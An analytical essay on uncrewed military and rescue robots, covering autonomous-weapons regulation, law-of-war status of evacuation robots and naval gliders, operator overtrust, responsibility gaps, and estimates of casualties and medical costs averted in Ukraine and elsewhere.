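A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, went further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near-miss reports could be particularly useful for unarmed vehicles, if the Pentagon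 included such vehicles. The draft gives much of the testing work to DOT&E, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The United Nations talks

A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told delegates that the agreed elements included human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, according to an unofficial transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

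The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and other technology combined into one system that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. This wording could cover a seabed sensor and a torpedo launcher many kilometres apart if the sensor's report automatically fired the torpedo. It does not cover them if an officer makes the decision to fire, however quickly.

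States disagree about what to do next. Austria wants to negotiate a protocol with binding limits. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and thinks each state should choose its own methods of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the September report "significantly watered down", but adds that a record number of states now support negotiations. Campaigners quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents. The decision was left to a conference in Geneva on 16–20 November (Reaching Critical Will, *Seventh CCW Review Conference*). Even a binding treaty on these lines would hardly cover rescue robots or unarmed gliders.

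### Ammunition forward, wounded back

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 gives vehicles that carry the wounded the same protection as mobile medical units, so an enemy must not attack them. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, defines a medical transport as any means of transport "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" under the control of a party to the conflict. Neither treaty requires a driver or a medic on board, so a robot can qualify for protection.

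The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to a robot that carries both ammunition and casualties. When it takes ammunition to the front, it is an ordinary military target, and painting a red cross on it would misuse the emblem without protecting the robot. On the way back, the same robot may carry only a wounded man.

The Protocol allows temporary medical transports, provided that they do nothing but medical work for the whole of a limited period. One can argue that the return trip is such a period. The commander would have to assign the robot to evacuation, remove any remaining ammunition and keep it on medical work until the patient was safe. (The wounded man's own rifle should not be a problem, because the Convention makes an exception for small arms taken from the wounded.)

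The opposing argument is that a robot which changes jobs every hour never really leaves the supply service. The operator in Pokrovsk, for example, was delivering mines when he saw a wounded soldier. He made a humane decision on the spot, but probably no one formally reassigned the robot. A Russian pilot who had watched it deliver the mines would have had little reason to think its status had changed.

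Even if the robot is a lawful target, an attacker may not aim at the man on it, because his wounds have taken him out of the fight. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must count him when weighing the harm of hitting the robot. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, includes wounded soldiers in that calculation. The US Defense Department has taken the view, in its law-of-war manual, that wounded soldiers near a military target have accepted the risk. The Red Cross view would make it hard to justify killing a visible patient to destroy one supply robot, while the US view gives him much less protection.

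A camera could also put a casualty robot's protection in doubt. Using a medical unit as an observation post is a standard example of an act that can end its protection, normally after a warning. Ukraine's Delta system combines video from many sources and helps units find targets. If the robot sends video to Delta, Russia could argue that the robot is doing reconnaissance.

A brigade could avoid most of these arguments by keeping some robots for medical work only and separating their video from the targeting system. It would then make fewer supply runs, and passing robots would rescue fewer people. The legal advantage would also matter little on a front where the enemy responds to the word "evacuation" by sending drones.

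### Is an underwater glider a ship?

On 15 December 2016, the *Bowditch*, an American naval survey ship, was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese naval vessel lowered a small boat and took one of them. The Americans were close enough to watch, and radioed to ask for it back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the message and left.

The Pentagon said the glider was collecting unclassified data about the water and called it a "sovereign immune vessel". China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering passing ships. Five days later China returned the glider near where it had been taken.

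The legal question is whether a glider counts as a ship, a term that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) does not define. UNCLOS gives warships, and ships that a state uses only for non-commercial service, complete immunity on the high seas, so no other state may seize them there. The same rule applies in the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. The United States hasn't joined UNCLOS but largely treats it as customary law.

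A glider is hard to classify as a warship because UNCLOS requires warships to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The United States instead claims immunity for it as a ship in government service. The naval lawyers James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo argued soon after the seizure that China had violated the glider's immunity. In favour of this view, the glider navigates, belongs to a state and does the same kind of work as a survey ship. It would also be odd if another state could lawfully seize a government vessel just because it had no crew.

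One argument against treating a two-metre glider as a ship is that it carries only its own instruments and could be considered equipment of the *Bowditch*, like a sonar on a long cable. Ship status also brings duties. The international collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, which a glider can't do in the ordinary sense. A state that claims a ship's privileges for its gliders may have to explain how they meet these duties.

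Even if the owner lost this argument, the glider would still have some legal protection, because it is state property and other states must have regard for lawful activities at sea. But the owner would be relying on general rules about property instead of a clear ban on seizure.

China returned the glider without settling whether it had immunity. China said it had taken the glider for safety reasons, and didn't accept that the glider was a ship. The case is better evidence that a state may return a cheap, unclassified vehicle to end a dispute than that it recognises a right to immunity.

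A contractor will own and run the vehicles in Britain's Atlantic Net, so they may not qualify for the immunity for ships in government service, which applies to ships a state owns or operates. Britain could argue that it directs the service and uses the information for defence, but its case would be simpler if the Royal Navy owned the vehicles.

Armed forces may capture enemy military equipment in war, so immunity wouldn't have protected the American vehicle that Iran displayed in September 2026 if the two countries were still in an armed conflict. In another state's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, UNCLOS requires underwater vehicles in innocent passage to travel on the surface and show their flag. A glider that spies while submerged there breaks that rule, but it is less certain whether the coastal state may keep it.

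### Several robots, one supervisor

When the link does work, the supervisor may still be too busy to use it. A simple model in robotics estimates how many machines one operator can manage:

number of robots = 1 + time a robot can work alone ÷ time the operator must give it

If a robot can work for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the answer is six. But this assumes that the robots take turns. If each of the six needs help for a sixth of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a second robot needs help while the operator is dealing with the first is:

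1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%

With three robots it would be 31%. In practice, a jammer or a change in the weather may stop all the robots at once. A commander who gives one operator six casualty robots has therefore accepted that some patients will wait, whatever the operator does.

Zhou and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that the mental effort of monitoring several robots often offsets the efficiency they add. They also cite disaster drills in which professionals spent a disproportionate amount of time working out where the robot was and what it was doing.

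A supervisor may also trust a machine too much. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers to follow a robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed away from the door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it make a mistake.

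Because the sample was small, a result of 13 out of 13 is consistent with a true rate as low as 79%. The robot was also labelled "emergency guide robot", and some volunteers may have suspected that the fire wasn't real. But in a follow-up with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Later experiments in other settings gave mixed results. In 2017 Robinette and two of the same colleagues let people choose whether to have a robot guide them through a virtual maze. After it performed badly, their stated trust in it roughly halved, and trust was closely related to whether they used it again. In 2024 Colin Holbrook, Alan Wagner and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in pictures and then showed them a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, people changed most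 of their decisions to match.

People can evidently learn from a robot's mistakes in some conditions, but they seem to rely on it more when the situation is urgent or the evidence is unclear. Those are also the times when a military operator is likely to be asked for confirmation. Dimša and colleagues cite the 2016 result as one reason to judge rescue robots by how many people get out as well as by how much people trust them. In their simulation, a robot that adapted its guidance to the victims rescued more of them, but their trust in it did not detectably increase.

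Human confirmation adds much less safety if the operator tends to agree with the software. If the software wrongly labels 10% of harmless objects as mines, an operator who catches four-fifths of these errors reduces the figure to 2%, but one who catches only a fifth leaves it at 8%. A navy could measure how many errors operators catch by mixing known errors into the images during training. It could also have operators make a judgement before seeing the software's answer.

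RAND's *Robots, Drones, and AI, Oh My* (2024) gives an example of overreliance. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and killed its two crew. RAND describes the battery as operating autonomously, but a British inquiry found that the battery's crew fired. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew had a limited picture of the airspace and little time to decide. The inquiry also pointed to how the system classified missiles, the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's identification equipment.

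### Commander, operator, maker and tester

People were at the controls in the Patriot case, and responsibility was still hard to assign because so many decisions contributed to the deaths. With an uncrewed vehicle, people make more of those decisions before the mission.

| Who | What they decide | When they are likely to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where the vehicle goes and within what limits | The mission went beyond what the vehicle had shown it could do |
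| Operator | How to respond to reports and requests | There was time to check a warning, and the operator didn't |
| Maker | The design, and the data that trains the software | The company knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it |
| Tester | The test conditions and what the results support | The tester vouched for performance in conditions nobody had tried |

Suppose a glider mistakes a friendly submarine for a Russian one. An analyst accepts the report within seconds, and the crew of a patrol aircraft trusts the analyst and attacks the submarine. The glider's maker may have had no recordings of that submarine. The testers may have worked in quieter water and said so, and the commander may have sent the glider into a busy channel anyway. The commander who ordered the attack would be most responsible, because verifying the target was part of that decision. The maker would be more to blame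 if it had hidden an error rate that would have made the commander hesitate.

Some philosophers think autonomy can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control what it does, so holding them responsible would be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in 2007, arguing that neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly answer for an attack the machine chose, and that punishing a machine makes no sense.

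The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the exact result. A commander who sends an untested vehicle into a crowded strait may not know which ship it will hit, but knows enough to be at fault if it hits one. This reply answers much of the argument as it applies to today's vehicles, which mostly follow routes and limits that people have set.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the software changes after testing. In the trial near Hawaii described earlier, operators retrained Lockheed Martin's submarine-hunting software on new sounds in minutes. The tester had assessed an earlier version, the maker hadn't chosen the new recordings, and the operators probably couldn't tell what else the retraining had changed. A navy could require a quick test on a fixed set of recordings before anyone uses the new version, and name the officer who approves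 it. That officer would then be responsible unless the test was inadequate.

The law also leaves gaps in responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a careless decision about a vehicle's limits may not be a war crime. A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but a machine can't commit a crime. The state is still responsible to other states for what its armed forces do, although this doesn't identify the person who made the mistake.

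Injured people can also go uncompensated when no autonomous system is involved. American service members generally can't sue their government for injuries connected with their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court also limited claims against manufacturers. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a manufacturer can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. An American soldier injured by an evacuation robot might therefore have no one to sue, even if everybody agreed that the design was bad.

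Investigators also need evidence to assign responsibility, and the records aboard a vehicle may be lost with it. A navy can keep the orders, software version and test results ashore, with the name of the officer who approved the mission. Investigators could then judge whether the officer took a reasonable risk, even if they never learn what happened to the vehicle.

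## Do these systems reduce casualties?

The best argument for uncrewed vehicles is that they have no crew to be killed if a shell hits. A commander can be at fault for sending a person into danger when a machine would have done the job. In one Ukrainian rescue, six robots were lost before a seventh brought the soldier out. If those six had been ambulances with a driver and a medic, twelve people would have been in them. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, considers the loss of the robots justifiable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

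The robots probably saved the man and spared any crews that would have tried to reach him before the commander gave up, likely fewer than twelve rescuers in all. Few commanders would send a sixth ambulance after losing five, though some persist, as those of the 92nd Brigade did after a drone killed the driver of its M113.

### Unnecessary risk

In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft when they can. The principle behind his argument, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, also fits machines on land and under water. The argument runs roughly like this:

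1. A commander orders someone to achieve a good goal.
2. Other things being equal, the commander must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
3. An uncrewed vehicle can achieve the goal without that risk, and without acting unjustly or making the world worse.
4. The commander must therefore use the uncrewed vehicle.

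The principle is hard to reject. Ordering a diver to swim to a mine would be reckless if an available robot could do the job equally well. People disagree mainly about when the principle's conditions hold.

The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests that the obligation to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling if their orders serve an unjust aim. A conscript in an unjust war still has a claim not to die needlessly. But robots that protect him may also help his army do wrong, and ending the war would protect him better.

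The machine also has to do the job as well as a person would. Suppose divers would clear 99 of 100 mines and a robot would clear 95. Using only the robot spares the divers but leaves merchant crews with five mines instead of one. Strawser's principle doesn't require using only the robot, because it rules out means that make the world worse. It would support sending the robot first and keeping the divers for the mines the robot can't clear. Similarly, a medic who can reach a bleeding soldier in ten minutes may be right to take the risk if a robot would arrive three hours later.

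### Were lives saved 22,000 times?

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in a speech on 13 April 2026, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace*, that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. He said this meant "lives were saved more than 22,000 times", because a robot had gone into the most dangerous areas instead of a soldier.

He was speaking on a holiday for arms workers and offering other countries security partnerships, so this was partly advertising. He also said that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians holding it had surrendered. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, one assault north of Kharkiv fits this description, but the unit involved said it found Russian corpses there, and the press account reported no surrender.

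The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine was more careful in August. Its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) describes each mission as representing lives "potentially saved". But it still counts all the missions as carried out "in place of" military personnel, which assumes that a person would otherwise have gone on every one.

An uncrewed supply run saves a life only if someone would otherwise have died making it. If each of the 22,000 trips saved a life, and two people would otherwise have made each trip, an average of one of the two would have died every time, and no army could keep supplying its troops with such losses.

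Most of these missions deliver cargo. Besides evacuating its 600 wounded, the Third Army Corps moved about 4,500 tons in 18,000 missions, or about 250 kg per mission, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year*. Some of the ministry's evacuation missions also bring back the bodies of dead soldiers. Recovering a body can be as dangerous for the carriers as rescuing someone alive, so using a robot may keep them out of danger, but only if they would otherwise have gone.

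### A rough calculation

A more realistic estimate multiplies four numbers and subtracts a fifth:

casualties averted = missions × share that people would otherwise have made × people per trip × casualty risk per person − casualties that the robots cause or fail to prevent

*Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the August 2026 mission count used below. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

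| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 25,143 | 25,143 |
| Share that people would otherwise have made (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| People per trip (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Casualty risk per person per trip (assumed) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Casualties averted, before the subtraction | about 126 | about 905 |

These casualties include the wounded. If one in four died, the range would be about 31 to 226 lives, which is far below the number of missions but still many for one month.

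The number of people each robot trip replaces depends on how they would have carried the load. If soldiers took 250 kg on their backs, at 25 kg each, one robot would replace ten of them, and the low estimate would rise to about 630 casualties. If two people in a pickup truck could carry a tonne, they would move as much as four robots, and the low estimate would fall to about 31.

Averages can overstate the number of casualties averted, because people are least likely to make the most dangerous trips. Suppose half the missions use a fairly safe route, where each person would face a 0.2% risk and people would have made 90% of the trips. The other half use a route with a 5% risk, where people would have made only 10% of the trips. Using the averages, 50% of trips and a 2.6% risk, gives about 650 casualties averted. Calculating each route separately gives about 170.

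The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, according to Bidochko. A brigade couldn't have kept sending crews instead of robots with losses that high. It would have made fewer trips, waited for fog or given up some positions. But soldiers can't hold a position for long without water and ammunition, so a commander can't cancel every dangerous trip.

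Subtracting casualties among the drivers, operators and repair crews who support the robots could also matter. If one mission in 500 led to such a casualty, there would be about 50 in August. The low estimate would fall to about 75 and the high one to about 855.

This formula covers the people who would have made the trips, but not the patients who survive because a robot evacuated them. Bidochko describes a rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A robot travelled about 12 km each way in 12 hours, was hit by an FPV drone, briefly lost contact and brought the wounded soldier back alive. The robot may have saved his life, but it probably spared no crew, because none would have gone.

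Much of the benefit could come from saving patients like him. If robots raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points for each of the Third Army Corps' 600 wounded, they would have saved 60 lives. Under the low assumptions, the corps' 18,000 missions would have averted about 90 casualties among carriers, perhaps 22 of them deaths. Evacuation might then save more lives than all the supply runs, even though it accounts for about one mission in 30.

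### The 30% claim

Several publications cite what looks like direct evidence that robots reduce casualties. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* attributes to Ukraine's General Staff a report that robots "have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30 percent". In June 2026, Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* also described this reduction as something robots had achieved.

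The 30% figure seems to have started as a forecast. In November 2024 Vitaliy Dobryansky, who headed innovation work at the General Staff, said that robots could help cut losses by 30%, according to 112.ua's *Let robots perish, not people* (2024). Bidochko says the figure came from a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use might achieve in the units that robots support. Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, so an estimate from 2024 can't show what effect the larger fleet has had.

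The model may still have been right. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* reports that Ukraine suffers many of its casualties when people move in and out of front-line positions, which makes a large reduction in casualties plausible. But some of those people are soldiers going to or from their posts, who may have to walk as far as 25 km even if a robot brings their food. To prevent 30% of a unit's casualties, robots would need to take over tasks that cause at least 30% of them.

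Ukraine doesn't publish casualties by brigade and task, so outsiders can't check the claim against public before-and-after data. The army could check it by comparing units that had ground robots with units that didn't yet have them, since the number of units with robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. If, for example, monthly casualties fell from 100 to 80 in brigades that received robots and from 100 to 90 in similar brigades that didn't, the robots would account for about ten of the 20 fewer monthly casualties per brigade.

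It is hard to find similar brigades with and without robots to compare. The best-organised units may get robots first, or the army may send robots to the places with the worst fighting. The comparison also gets harder as robots spread, and the 3rd Assault Brigade now reports using them for all its battlefield evacuations. The Finnish simulation doesn't provide this comparison because every platoon in it had robots.

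Some indirect evidence comes from the Russian side of the front. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that losing these robots forces Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. If so, soldiers make many of the trips when robots aren't available, and the share in the formula is fairly high. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and the General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022, fewer than the hits claimed for 2026 alone. Hitting a robot doesn't always destroy it, which may explain part of the difference.

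Bomb disposal robots have a longer record. The British Army introduced the Wheelbarrow, a remotely controlled robot, in Northern Ireland in 1972, after bombs had killed several of its disposal officers. By one commonly cited count, explosions had destroyed more than 400 Wheelbarrows by 1978. A robot destroyed by a bomb is better evidence of a life saved than a completed delivery, because a person in its place would probably have died.

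The loss of 400 robots doesn't mean that 400 lives were saved. Without a Wheelbarrow robot, an officer might have pulled the bomb apart with a hook and a long rope, or waited for it to go off. Some bombs may have exploded only because a robot handled them clumsily. In mine clearance, the lack of reported American casualties at Hormuz is weak evidence that these systems reduce casualties unless we know how many dives took place.

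### Where the danger goes

Robots also move danger from one group of people to another. A trained operator is harder to replace than a machine, so an enemy has good reason to target the operator. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reports that Rubikon, an elite Russian unit, specialises in hunting and killing Ukrainian drone pilots. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian forces were also hunting drone operators near Kostiantynivka in early 2026, while attacking ground robots on the supply routes. A ground robot's crew, with its antennas and screens, would be a similar target.

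Repair crews go out after stranded robots, and other soldiers sometimes escort a robot from the start. In September 2026, the K-2 brigade sent a robot to evacuate civilians after a drone hit their house, and soldiers walked the whole route to protect the evacuation (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). The robot may have spared the soldiers from carrying stretchers, but they still had to enter the danger zone.

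A slow robot can leave the people waiting for it exposed for longer. Jorge Rivero, a retired American bomb-disposal technician, recalls in the Modern War Institute article that he once spent nearly 40 minutes driving a robot towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan while the rest of his team and its guards sat exposed. Suppose eight people were waiting and a technician on foot would have needed ten minutes. The robot would spare the technician ten minutes beside the bomb but keep eight people in the open for 30 minutes longer, a total of 240 person-minutes. Using the robot reduces the overall risk if a minute beside the bomb is more than 24 times as dangerous as a minute of waiting, which it usually would be.

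Rivero's robot also regularly lost its link, especially behind buildings and in ditches. When it did, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand, after the others had already waited for the robot.

Evacuating a patient by robot instead of ambulance may reduce expected deaths but increase the risk to the patient. Suppose the patient has a 20% chance of dying in a robot evacuation, while an ambulance has a 10% chance of a hit that kills the patient and both crew members. The robot causes 0.2 expected deaths and the ambulance 0.3, but the patient is twice as likely to die with the robot. If 95 of 100 robot missions failed, as Eugene expected of trips like his Starlink-only one, the robot could cause more deaths overall.

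Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. That question is worth asking about evacuation too. A soldier who would otherwise stay at the front has good reason to accept a 20% risk, but one who gives up a safer ambulance to keep its crew out of danger is making a sacrifice for them. If he can answer, someone should ask him first.

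Robots may also lead to missions that put people in danger elsewhere. If robots keep an isolated position supplied, its defenders may stay weeks longer instead of withdrawing. This may be worthwhile militarily, but a count of safe deliveries won't include the casualties among those defenders.

With armed drones, the risk may fall on civilians. Olsthoorn describes this problem with crewed aircraft in the 1999 Kosovo war, which killed about 500 civilians while NATO lost nobody in combat. NATO pilots could have bombed more precisely from lower altitudes, but at greater risk to themselves. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a pilot, so it may protect both civilians and its own side. But it can protect civilians only if a crewed aircraft would otherwise have made the same attack. Olsthoorn points out that a drone strike causes more civilian casualties than no attack.

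Operators can also suffer psychological harm from what they see. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* reports about the same level of post-traumatic stress among American drone operators as among troops in combat. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found a lower rate in a 2014 survey of about 1,000 US Air Force drone operators. About 4% reported symptoms serious enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18% in studies of troops returning from deployment.

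### Does less risk make war easier to choose?

A government that expects few casualties among its own forces may be quicker to use force. If robots halved an army's casualties per operation but its government ordered three times as many operations, the army's total casualties would rise by half. If each operation still did the same harm to everyone else, the total harm to them would triple.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, but may kill one another because each side threatens the other. In his view, this permission weakens if one side faces no danger, and force becomes more like policing, which should target only people who have done wrong. Kahn also thought that citizens would more readily let a president decide alone to use force if it didn't put their own lives at risk, which would weaken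 democratic control.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute article applies a similar argument to American law. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to tell Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. If a president sends only machines, the law might not apply.

Presidents have used a version of this argument. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the 60-day limit didn't apply to the bombing of Libya, partly because American forces were in little danger. In 2025 the Trump administration said much the same about its attacks on suspected drug boats, which it carried out largely with drones. Both campaigns continued past 60 days. These cases are good evidence that low risk can weaken a legal limit on force, though they don't prove that either president would have held back if the risk had been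 higher.

In survey experiments reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support attacks with drones than with ground troops. Part of this effect may come from air power in general, since piloted aircraft also allow attacks without ground troops. Survey answers are also only weak evidence about decisions to go to war.

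Uncrewed systems may make a crisis easier to contain once it has begun. In war games run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon could also play down Iran's capture of an underwater vehicle in September 2026 much more easily than it could have played down the capture of a crew.

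According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser answers the worry about riskless killing by arguing that drones continue a long history of moving fighters farther from their enemies. If artillery is acceptable, distance alone can't make a drone wrong. This answers Kahn's point about mutual danger fairly well, since a sniper doesn't become a murderer just because nobody can shoot back. But it doesn't answer Kahn's political point that drones make force easier to choose, because artillery and bombers may have done the same.

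A stronger reply is that exposing soldiers to unnecessary danger is a cruel way to restrain politicians. The soldiers would suffer the harm, and the politicians might go to war anyway. A legislature could instead require a vote on any lasting use of force, whether or not the country's troops are in danger. It would also have to enforce the rule, which Congress failed to do over Libya.

The objection that these systems make governments more willing to start wars is much weaker for machines that don't attack anyone. Ukraine uses robots to carry its wounded, but it is fighting because it was invaded. Mine clearance is a less clear case, since a government that expects to reopen a strait with few losses may worry less about starting a war in which the enemy could mine it.

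The objection hardly applies to disaster rescue, because having robots doesn't make disasters more likely. Rescuers with a robot may still search a building they would otherwise have left alone, but this puts them in more danger only if the robot finds someone and they have to go in.

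## Do they reduce medical and other costs?

If a robot keeps a soldier out of danger, the soldier doesn't need surgery, an artificial leg or a disability pension. The American journalist David Francis made this the main financial argument for military robots in his 2013 Fiscal Times article *How a New Army of Robots Can Cut the Defense Budget*. "The real savings come through medical costs," he wrote, because a robot needs neither long-term care nor treatment for post-traumatic stress. He gave no figure for these savings, but he compared the cost of keeping a soldier in Afghanistan, $850,000 a year, with the $230,000 price of a small tracked robot called the TALON.

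*Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), published in the journal Military Review, repeated both numbers in the comparison. A summary of its argument from The Atlas Society, an American non-profit, still lists each soldier in Afghanistan as "currently" costing $850,000, although the figure dates from 2012 and American troops left in 2021.

### A soldier's year and a robot's price

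Robert Hale, then the Pentagon's comptroller, gave the $850,000 figure in answer to a senator's question at a budget hearing. The Pentagon's figure had until recently been $600,000, according to *Cost of Troops in Afghanistan is Rising* by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank. The centre included costs, such as construction, that it believed the Pentagon had left out, and got $1.4 million for 2012. Both the Pentagon and the centre divided war spending by the number of troops. Their averages include shipping, housing, feeding and defending a soldier, according to Time's *The Nearly $1 Million-a-Year Soldier*, while a sergeant's basic pay was about $30,000.

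The average cost per soldier doesn't show what an army would save by sending one fewer soldier. Suppose a war has $30 billion a year in fixed costs, such as bases and aircraft, and each soldier adds $300,000.

100,000 troops: $30 billion ÷ 100,000 + $300,000 = $600,000 each

50,000 troops: $30 billion ÷ 50,000 + $300,000 = $900,000 each

Replacing one soldier saves $300,000 in both cases. The average cost per U.S. soldier in Afghanistan also rose as troops left. It had been about $1.3 million for years, and the 2014 budget would have raised it to $2.1 million, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Each U.S. Troop In Afghanistan Now Costs $2.1 Million*.

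The robot's price is also problematic because it is for SWORDS, an armed version of the TALON. The manufacturer's project lead told Hawaii Reporter that the first four had cost roughly $230,000 each and that he hoped to lower the price to between $150,000 and $180,000 in production. DefenceTalk's *More TALON Robots for the US Military* describes awards worth $124 million for up to 1,200 of the cheaper, ordinary bomb-disposal TALONs, or about $103,000 each if the Navy bought them all. The Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007 but never used their guns in combat, so they are poor evidence that a robot can take a soldier's place.

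Even with better numbers, a yearly cost can't be compared directly with a purchase price. If a $230,000 robot lasts five years, it costs $46,000 a year before repairs. But a soldier has to drive it, from up to a mile away according to Time's *Sword Unmanned Vehicle*, so the army pays for both. The army saves money only if robots let it send fewer people. Etzioni and Etzioni cite a general who suggested in 2014 that support robots could eventually shrink a brigade from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 without making it less effective. This was only a hope, but such a cut would save a great deal, much of it in pay and supplies rather than medical care.

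### What a war injury costs

Treating a wounded soldier starts with evacuation, surgery and weeks in hospital. Rehabilitation may take months or years, and disability payments and further treatment can last for life. In the United States the armed forces pay for most of the early care, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays for most of what comes later. Preventing an injury would therefore save the defence budget only part of the cost, and the VA would save much of the rest, decades later.

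In *One Injured Soldier of War Costs the U.S. $2 million* (The Fiscal Times, 2013), Francis got his figure by dividing $1.7 trillion in benefits by 866,181 casualties. This doesn't measure the cost of an injury, because $800 billion of the benefits, almost half, was for TRICARE, which covers serving troops and their families whether or not anyone is wounded. The casualty count was also about 16 times the number of Americans wounded in action in Iraq and Afghanistan.

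His total drew on the work of Linda Bilmes, a Harvard economist. Bilmes (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans*, doubled her earlier projections to between $2.2 trillion and $2.5 trillion by 2050, most of it not yet paid. She attributes the increase partly to very high rates of disability, more generous benefits and more expensive medicine. Disability payments make up about $1.4 trillion and medical care about $900 billion, according to War History Online's *The Cost Of Caring For Afghanistan And Iraq Veterans*.

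These totals cover everyone who served, including people with hearing loss or illnesses that no evacuation robot would have prevented. Such forecasts are also very uncertain. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2010 review in which estimates of the cost of care over 40 years ranged from $57 billion to $717 billion.

Estimating what a robot saves by preventing a wound requires comparing wounded veterans with similar veterans who weren't wounded. *Long-Term Health Care Costs for Service Members Injured in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Stewart, Ambardar and colleagues, 2023) compared 7,984 such pairs, matched by age, sex and branch of service, for up to ten years. After adjustment for other differences, a combat injury added $12,386 to the VA's health costs in the first year and between $1,766 and $2,597 in each later year. These added costs totaled $234 million, or about $29,000 per injured veteran.

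That is surprisingly little, partly because about 61% of the injuries were mild. The adjustments may also have removed some of the real cost. For example, the researchers held post-traumatic stress disorder constant, but if a wound causes the disorder, treating it is part of the cost of the wound.

The $29,000 also leaves out care in military hospitals. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the median cost of that care was $142,214 over 3.3 years. Adding the two figures gives a crude estimate of about $171,000 for roughly the first decade of care, crude because it combines a median from one group with an average from another.

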